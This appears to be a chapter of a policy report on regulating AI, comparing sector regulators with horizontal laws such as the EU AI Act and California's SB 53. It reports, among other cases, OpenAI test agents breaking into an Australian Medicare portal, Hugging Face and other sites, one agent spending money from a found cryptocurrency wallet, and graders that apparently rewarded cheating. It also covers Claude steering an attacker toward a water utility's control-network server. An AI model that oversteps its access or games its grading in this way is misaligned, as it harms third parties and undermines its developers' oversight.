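Sector rules can only partly reach harm that starts outside the sector. A sector regulator can make its industry harder to attack and quicker to recover, but it can't stop a criminal from using a chatbot or correct the way a developer trains its models. Even a good survey of which firms use which model, like the Bank of England's, doesn't cover harm from AI that the victim never bought. A break-in at a Mexican water utility, another at an Australian government website and the discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption all began with such AI. In each case, the sector regulator had little of the information and no power over the source.

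### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organizations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. In January the attacker got into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked the industrial security company Dragos to study the attack on the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 of the attacker's files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

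Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the stolen data and write reports in Spanish. Claude's main program was 17,000 lines long, and Claude kept revising it as parts failed. Dragos estimates that this cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

The attacker also told Claude to survey the office network. Claude found a server that connected the network to the utility's operational technology and flagged it as a valuable target. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* points out that the attacker hadn't asked for this and showed no real knowledge of industrial equipment. Claude then recommended guessing the server's password. Two rounds of automated guessing failed, and the attacker went back to stealing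 data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems.

Dragos cautioned that the techniques were all publicly known and that attacks like this one rely on familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and badly separated networks. A skilled hacker would probably have noticed the same server. Claude made the attack faster and supplied expertise that this attacker lacked. Dragos also said it hadn't seen real attackers using AI that could disrupt industrial systems on its own.

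That last judgment dates from May 2026 and concerns attacks that used models developers have since replaced. In July an OpenAI agent broke into a technology company during a test, without a person directing it. The company didn't run industrial equipment, so Dragos may still be right about pumps and valves, but its finding is better evidence about last winter's attacks than about what current models can do.

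Apart from the attacker, only Anthropic and OpenAI had systems that handled the requests as they came in. The utility could at most have seen unusual activity on its own network. Yet an outside security company uncovered the campaign. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*, OpenAI said it had banned the accounts involved. It also said that another company's models had carried out the attack and that the attacker had used OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model to analyze and summarize what was stolen. The magazine asked Anthropic for comment but didn't report a reply.

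OpenAI argued in its defense that legitimate security teams also need to analyze data on this scale. The argument is fair, because a request to summarize documents looks much the same whether or not someone stole them. Requests to guess a utility's password are easier to recognize as suspicious, although an attacker can pretend to be an authorized tester.

A Mexican water regulator could have required a stronger login on the server that Claude found, but it had no obvious power over two American developers, and nobody has identified the attacker. An American water regulator would be in much the same position with a domestic attack, because both water bills before Congress put duties on utilities.

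Developers can restrict dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A limit like this protects water utilities in every country, which no sector rule can do. But OpenAI decided who counted as trusted, and a security contractor it left out could not appeal to a water regulator.

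### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, harm began inside an AI developer, with no attacker involved. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health statistics institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data.

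The Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to work out who knew what and when:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
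| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials have been told | 92 |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*).

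A legal reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because OpenAI didn't know about the breach for up to 54 days. It found the breach by going back over billions of test and training runs, then waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. If a 72-hour deadline had started on August 12, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, almost four weeks sooner.

The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for about 36 hours. Australia's AI Safety Institute, an obvious place to send such a report, was among the bodies that took nine days to find out.

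Services Australia could also have caught the break-in itself, since it happened on the agency's own server. The portal let an outsider run commands without an account or password. A strict security rule for government websites might have led the agency to find that flaw before the outsider did.

*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had also accessed three other Australian agencies. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. One agent bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it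 to finish a task. A health regulator could have taken an interest in the first case and a financial regulator in the second, but neither would have had a reason to connect them.

The victim sometimes finds out before the developer does. During a July test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company whose online library AI researchers use to share models and data. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. At Services Australia the developer found out before the victim, so neither developers nor victims can rely on the other to raise the alarm.

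Training may be part of the cause. Developers often train an AI model using grades that another model gives its work. In the hospital bed case, Forlini reports, the grader didn't consistently mark the agent's behavior as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating in this way. If he is right, it would have been most useful to inspect OpenAI's grading, which no hospital or bank supervisor has the authority to do.

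OpenAI says it has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all such runs. These changes protect potential victims in every industry, but OpenAI made them voluntarily, after the break-ins.

Australia had little direct power over OpenAI. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and offered to help work out how developers and governments should handle such incidents.

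Existing law may fit poorly when AI gains unauthorized access to data. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how the country's criminal and privacy laws might apply in such cases. Hacking offenses usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI told the agent to break in. The Australian government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

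### Weaknesses in shared encryption

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but finding those primes from the result would take far too long to be practical. A shortcut to solving such a problem threatens every system that relies on it. Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and city power grids (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

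AI models have become good at finding such shortcuts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, describes two results. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other was a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

The next findings did affect systems in use, and the developers kept the details secret. On December 2 the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said in a joint statement with CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers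 had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The companies consulted officials on what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods.

Organizations have to replace a cryptographic method when its mathematics has a weakness, because they can't patch the weakness like a bug in one company's product. The government wants them to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of standards built to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say their discoveries don't affect those standards.

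The talks had gone on in private since the summer, VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST office, about their unexpectedly fast progress. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, and it was unclear whether all of them had. The NSA disputes this and says it isn't slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

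Sector regulators don't appear in any of these accounts. The joint government statement reminds companies in finance, energy, health care and other sectors that they are responsible for secure services, but it doesn't order them to do anything. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA's detailed guidance is aimed mainly at classified and military systems and their contractors. The guidance lists encryption methods to remove without saying that any of them has been broken. A bank or hospital regulator couldn't use these documents to find out which of its companies' systems were at risk.

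There is a good case for the secrecy. Dozens of federal agencies regulate cybersecurity, and telling them all would have made a leak more likely. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A thief could use the method before anyone had replaced the weak encryption. The NSA also had the expertise to judge the findings, which most sector regulators lack.

But the secrecy also caused problems. The first warnings caused enough confusion that experts had to explain that there was no evidence of AI cracking modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements.

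VandeHei says that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes slows their release, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also says that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He doesn't name his sources, so his claims deserve some caution. If they are accurate, the United States already has a kind of horizontal control over developers, but it has no published criteria, so neither a utility nor its regulator could tell what the NSA had checked.

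The arrangement also relied on the developers reporting voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to report, since they use the same encryption as everyone else. A foreign developer might have kept such a discovery for its own government, and the two companies note that American labs aren't the only ones doing this research.

### Who could have done what?

| | Monterrey | Medicare portal | Encryption |
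|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the key information? | The two developers, whose models handled the requests | OpenAI, once it reviewed its records | Anthropic and OpenAI, then the NSA |
| Who could act at the source? | The developers, by refusing requests or closing accounts | OpenAI, by restricting and monitoring its test agents | Nobody can repair the mathematics, but the developers can guard their methods |
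| What limited the authorities? | The victim was in Mexico, the developers were in the United States, and the attacker is unknown | The victim was in Australia and the developer in the United States | The NSA's guidance mainly covers national security systems |
| What could a rule for the victims have required? | A stronger login and better separation of the networks | A more secure portal, and staff who watch for break-ins | A plan and a deadline for replacing old encryption |

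### Would better defenses be enough?

One reply is that regulators don't need to reach the source if the targets can protect themselves. The utility in Monterrey kept the attacker out of its control systems even though a single password protected them. Better passwords and fewer exposed modems would have stopped many of the July 2026 attacks on American water utilities, and the owner of the Medicare portal could have fixed its flaw.

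*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Resilience covers both keeping attackers out and continuing to operate if they get in. Its main advantage is that it works regardless of who the attacker is or which model they use. If Anthropic bans a criminal, the criminal can switch to a model that anyone can download, but a utility with a second login check is safer whichever model the criminal uses.

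Resilience also suits sector regulators, which can make companies practice running essential services by hand.

The main objection concerns speed. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets including hospitals and water plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several of the signatories sell AI or security services, so they gain from some of the alarm. But there is other evidence that attacks move faster than repairs. At Monterrey, Claude built and revised tools in hours, while many of the smaller organizations in ENISA's survey took months to fix critical flaws.

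Encryption gives the clearest comparison between finding a flaw and repairing it. In July Anthropic's published results affected nothing in use, and by early December two developers had found weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on. The private talks began in the summer, so the progress may have been even faster than the announcements suggest. Replacing the encryption will take much longer:

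| Who is switching to post-quantum cryptography | Target |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| High-value and high-impact systems under a June 2026 executive order | 2030 for exchanging encryption keys, 2031 for digital signatures |
| Federal agencies, for everything else | 2035 |

The two developers brought their own deadline forward by several years, so organizations with money and expert staff can move quickly. A town with two water operators and decades-old controllers will find it much harder. The NSA warned that organizations that buy equipment without the new encryption may later have to replace the hardware, which would be expensive for a small utility.

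AI also helps defenders. The August letter's signatories said it was already giving them new ways to fix weaknesses, and if a friendly developer finds a flaw first, attackers may never get to use it. This could favor defense in the long run, because a flaw is gone for good once everyone has repaired it. Until then, finding flaws depends mostly on computing power, which a few companies can buy in large amounts, while installing repairs depends on thousands of separate organizations. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where to look on machines that don't have it yet.

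Dragos expects prevention alone to become less effective as models improve, and wants operators to monitor their industrial networks and be ready to respond. A regulator that follows this advice would emphasize detection and recovery over lists of known flaws.

Recovery doesn't help with stolen information, though. A water plant can restart, but a hospital can't make its patients' records private again. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. A hospital that switches to stronger encryption in 2031 will protect what it sends from then on, but not what someone copied in 2026.

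Strengthening defenses within the sector is still the best use of a sector regulator's time, and much of that work is cheap and overdue. But it leaves each organization to defend itself against faults that one developer could fix for all of them. A regulator with authority over developers could have required OpenAI to cut its test agents off from the live internet before June, which would have made the security of the Medicare portal much less important.

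## What do horizontal AI laws cover, and where do they fall short?

Horizontal AI laws cover certain uses of AI in any industry, as well as the companies that develop general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at large developers. These laws give authorities some power over the source of incidents like the Medicare break-in, a power no health regulator had. But they rely heavily on safety plans that developers write themselves, and they do little to help a hospital or water utility use a model safely.

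### Uses and models in the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to what they are for. It bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used for particular purposes in eight fields, among them hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. High-risk systems also include AI that affects the safety of products such as medical devices, if EU law requires an outside body to check the product.

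The company that builds a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must follow the supplier's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every developer must document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

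Developers of the most advanced models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from a model's most powerful capabilities. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, covers only harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain", from the developer to the companies that use its model. Such harm is similar to the correlated failures that sector regulators struggle to see.

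The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. According to the European Commission, most have signed a code of practice that spells out how. Each signatory writes and follows its own safety framework. The code gives a developer two days to make a first report if its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI took 29 days to warn Services Australia after recording the Medicare incident. But reports under the code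 go to the Commission, so they wouldn't necessarily reach the victim any sooner.

### New dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that many countries hadn't set up their authorities. They did not change the dates for model developers.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
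|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in the eight fields | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
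| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The EU's rules for model developers are in force, but most duties for those who build and use high-risk systems will not apply for about a year or more. Even then, the Act will exempt systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the duties apply can keep selling identical units afterwards, which gives vendors a reason to launch early.

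It isn't clear whether replacing the general-purpose model inside a product would count as a significant change, though doing so could alter the product's behavior more than anything else the vendor does.

### The AI Office's first cases

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for models. Since August 2026 it can demand documents, test a model and order the developer to reduce a risk, and the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use these powers when those aren't enough.

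The EU's enforcement powers arrived shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports more than 30 recipients. In September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

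In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organizations. Constantin (2026) writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that, besides the Hugging Face case, an Anthropic model had gained access to three organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

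It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the two incidents under investigation, because both happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Lawyers say this exemption applies to the incidents, Constantin reports.

There are decent arguments against the lawyers' reading. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that can reach other people's servers is arguably in the real world. The Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers to assess systemic risks from "the development" of their models, as well as from their sale and use. If the lawyers are nevertheless right, the EU's horizontal law can't deal with some of the clearest cases of harm that begins at a developer.

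The AI Office doesn't appear to have fined anyone or withdrawn a model by early December. Its staff is small for the job. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counted 40 people working on AI safety. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Omnibus includes a promise of "adequate resources" but no figure.

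Still, 36 specialists is far more per company than any water regulator has, and a panel of 60 outside experts can advise them. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping their developers' control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. How useful the specialists are will depend on whether they can test unreleased models, which depends partly on the dispute over the research exemption.

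### Is the computing threshold out of date?

The threshold of 10^25 operations reflects the technology of 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The Commission can make the change without a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, MLex reported in 2025, while researchers including Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving developers a way to show that their model isn't dangerous.

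Raising the threshold would let a small office concentrate on fewer developers, but it wouldn't help with capable models that need little computing, such as o1-mini, which California's vetoed bill would have missed. The Commission's power to designate individual models partly addresses this problem, but only if its staff notice such a model in time.

Wang and colleagues argue that rules on models end up broad and shallow. This criticism fits the duties that apply to every developer better than the extra duties for advanced models. For example, evaluating a model's ability to attack computer networks is a fairly specific task, and the results matter to every industry.

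### One medical product, several authorities

Suppose a hospital buys software that reads chest scans, built on a general-purpose model that the software company rents. EU medical device law already requires an outside organization to check the software before it goes on sale. From August 2028, that check must also cover the AI Act. After the sale, a national authority will supervise the product, the AI Office will supervise the developer of the underlying model, and the data protection authority will oversee how the hospital handles patients' records.

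The AI Office supervises some products directly, mainly those where one company made both the model and the system built on it. The Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from this arrangement, as well as medical devices and other regulated products. National authorities therefore keep most of the work in hospitals and utilities, but they started slowly. Marcelin (2026) reports in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 countries appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points. Marcelin also notes researchers' concern that relying so much on national authorities could lead to uneven enforcement. The delays in adopting the EU's cybersecurity directive make this concern plausible.

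Critics of the Act also say it makes companies prove the same things twice, once under product law and once under AI law. In the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislators mainly reply that the two laws address different problems. Medical device law wasn't designed to deal with bias, unpredictable behavior or attacks on a model, so the AI Act complements it "without duplicating" it. Companies can add AI risks to their existing quality system, and the organizations that check products can apply once for approval under both laws.

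This reply is convincing in principle, but the same legislators made concessions that suggest the critics were partly right. Where product law already gives at least as much protection, companies may be able to skip the matching requirement in the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2027 to decide which requirements and products this applies to.

Legislators went further for machinery, accepting that the machinery regulation and the AI Act might overlap and moving AI in machines to "a sectoral approach". Manufacturers will follow the machinery regulation, and the Commission must add AI requirements to it that give the same level of protection and apply by August 2028. Until the machinery regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the essential health and safety requirements apply in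 the meantime.

Within two years of the AI Act entering into force, the EU had returned one industry, machinery, to sector law. Machine makers have one set of rules to follow, and the condition about equal protection keeps some of the consistency that a horizontal law is meant to provide. But a new AI problem may now require updating both the AI Act and each sector law.

### The water utility again

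The Act's high-risk uses include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the Commission's draft guidelines a "narrow gateway" into this category.

The security agent from the earlier example, which watches a utility's network for intruders, might not fall under the Act's high-risk rules. The preamble says that components meant only for cybersecurity aren't safety components, but the Omnibus added that any system whose failure would endanger health or safety does count as one. An agent that only sends alerts would probably escape the high-risk rules, whereas one that can cut the connection to a pump might not.

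If the agent does count as high-risk, the vendor has to document and test it, and the utility has to follow the instructions and oversee it. The Act generally lets people affected by a high-risk system ask for an explanation of a decision, but not when the system runs critical infrastructure (RTR's *Deployer obligations*). It also doesn't require infrastructure operators to assess the effects on fundamental rights (Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*). These exceptions do less harm than they seem to, because a system that controls valves rarely makes decisions about individuals.

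The Act is more helpful with information. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's builder on what information and technical access the builder will get, and the Omnibus adds fines for failing to do so. This would let the utility's vendor learn some of what it otherwise couldn't from the developer. But the information goes to the vendor, and the duty doesn't apply if the agent isn't high-risk.

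There is also a loophole much like the one in Colorado's law. If another company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier normally has to help with documentation and testing, but not if it clearly said that its system wasn't to be used that way.

### State laws for large developers

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risk, what they do when a model proves dangerous, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from their own use of their models.

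SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers. An office inside the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, so a sector regulator will administer a horizontal law.

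| | EU AI Act, most advanced models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or designated by the Commission | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue |
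| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the code of practice | Published | Published |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

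Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large developers. No other state requires such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published when the governor signed the law in July 2026. Congress could still override all three state laws.

SB 53 penalizes a company for failing to publish a framework, making false statements, missing an incident report or breaking its own framework, but it doesn't set a required level of safety for models. This makes the size of the fines important. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $1 million for a violation, which is what it takes in every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be about $600 million.

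Holding companies to their own promises also encourages them to make vaguer ones. A developer that promises to delay any model that can break into a power company's systems takes a legal risk, while one that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" takes very little, so lawyers will tend to prefer the second wording. Publishing the frameworks encourages stronger promises, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare them and embarrass the companies with the weakest.

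Illinois's audits should make it harder for companies to break their promises, but they will be less useful when the promises are too weak. Whether the audits help will depend on how far auditors can test the models independently.

### Britain's regulators and China's registry

Britain relies mainly on its existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the right to challenge a decision, and left each regulator to apply them within its own powers. The government elected in 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but it hasn't passed a law to impose them.

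Britain's sectoral approach works reasonably well where a strong regulator exists. The Bank of England can survey financial firms about their models, and the medicines regulator can check diagnostic software. The approach works less well for hiring, which has no regulator of its own, although equality and data protection laws apply. Nobody in Britain supervises model developers as such. The AI Security Institute tests their models with their cooperation, but it can't stop a release.

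Britain and the EU also use horizontal laws that weren't written for AI. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation of the social network X under the EU's online platform law, after sexualized fake images from X's Grok tool spread on the site (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its own investigation that month under the Online Safety Act.

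China has no single AI law either, but it has many more binding rules than Britain. It has added them for one kind of service at a time: recommendation algorithms in 2022, synthetic media and public chatbots in 2023, and labels for AI-generated content in 2025. An amendment to its cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A single agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enforces most of these rules and keeps a common registry.

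A company must assess the security of a chatbot that could influence opinion and file it with the regulator before offering it to the Chinese public. A 2024 technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of them. Many of the questions concern political content, so passing gives little indication of whether the model would follow an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a document.

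Companies that build an app on a model already in China's registry go through a simpler registration and must tell users which model the app runs on. Western regulators could use a similar rule. If a model turned out to be flawed, Chinese officials would have a starting point for finding the affected apps, while American and European authorities would have to ask companies which models they use. But China's rules exempt organizations that use generative AI only internally, so a hospital's scheduling tool or a utility's maintenance assistant need not appear in the registry.

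### Would these laws deal with cross-cutting risks?

The EU has the strongest tools for dealing with a flaw in one model that affects many industries. Its AI Office can order the developer to fix the model for everyone, which no bank or hospital regulator could do, but it first has to find out about the flaw. Developers of advanced models report incidents to the AI Office, while companies that sell high-risk systems will mostly report to national authorities. If the same mistake appeared in a Portuguese hospital and a Polish power company, the reports could go to different countries' authorities, and neither would have to include the number of other organizations using the model.

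The state laws would help mainly with the largest disasters. A fault that led to thousands of people getting slightly wrong medical advice could do a lot of harm without meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, because no single incident would be big enough.

Horizontal laws do better against misuse outside any regulated industry, at least for some harms. The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent covers tools designed for that purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. Wang and colleagues had suggested filters as a safeguard of this kind, and a rule aimed at the technology seems justified here.

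Crimes like the attack on the Monterrey water utility are harder to prevent. The EU's code makes developers assess whether their models could help with serious cyberattacks. The Monterrey attacker reached only the office network and did too little damage to count as a catastrophe under California law. A developer could comply with all of these laws and still fail to detect an intruder who claims to be an authorized tester.

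The state laws look most ambitious on harm inside a developer, since California explicitly asks companies about the risks of using their own models. Yet California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer's monitoring also counts, but only if this shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. The EU's rules might have covered the break-in, subject to the argument about research. Any report would have gone to an office in Brussels or California, and these laws wouldn't have required OpenAI to warn the Australian agency.

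The laws offer the least guidance on how a hospital or utility should use a model. The state laws put no duties on deployers. The AI Act mostly requires them to follow the supplier's instructions, but the supplier of a scan-reading tool doesn't know how many radiologists work at night or how long the hospital could manage without the software. Rules on such matters need to come from someone who knows the industry.

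## How could sector regulators and a central authority share the work?

A central authority could supervise the companies that develop general-purpose models, while sector regulators control how banks, hospitals and utilities use them. This would let a few experts test models for every sector, and let sector regulators apply what they know about their industries, such as how long a town can manage without a water pump. The hard part is deciding who supervises a vendor that sells a utility its AI agent, and how to share incident reports that one side holds and the other needs. The United States hasn't settled on this division or any other. The White House opposes a new AI regulator, and Congress has debated several bills without passing any.

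### The case against a new regulator

The White House's March 2026 framework relies on existing regulators and includes little about AI developers. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy. It would also bar states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law. At the federal level, it asks only that national security agencies have the technical staff to understand the most advanced models and that they consult the companies that make them.

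The free-market think tank R Street supports this approach. In *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, it mainly objects to a growing patchwork of state laws, led by California and New York, that imposes confusing and costly requirements on companies that sell nationally. R Street wants federal law to override state laws mainly where they cover large developers and their models, and expects many other state laws to survive.

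The complaint that state rules are inconsistent is reasonable, since a developer releases the same model in every state. That supports having one set of rules for developers, but the White House framework would remove the state rules without replacing them with federal safety duties. A sector regulator couldn't fill the gap, because it has no authority over the developer.

The Trump administration has already moved some way towards central oversight. In June the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new advanced models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that before the November elections the White House had described the review process to a handful of technology companies but hadn't published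 the details. Civil society groups asked for the criteria, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

Republican leaders have resisted going further. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cause the country to lose its lead over China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His point about China is a better argument against a moratorium than against inspections, which needn't delay a model by much.

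### The case for supervising developers

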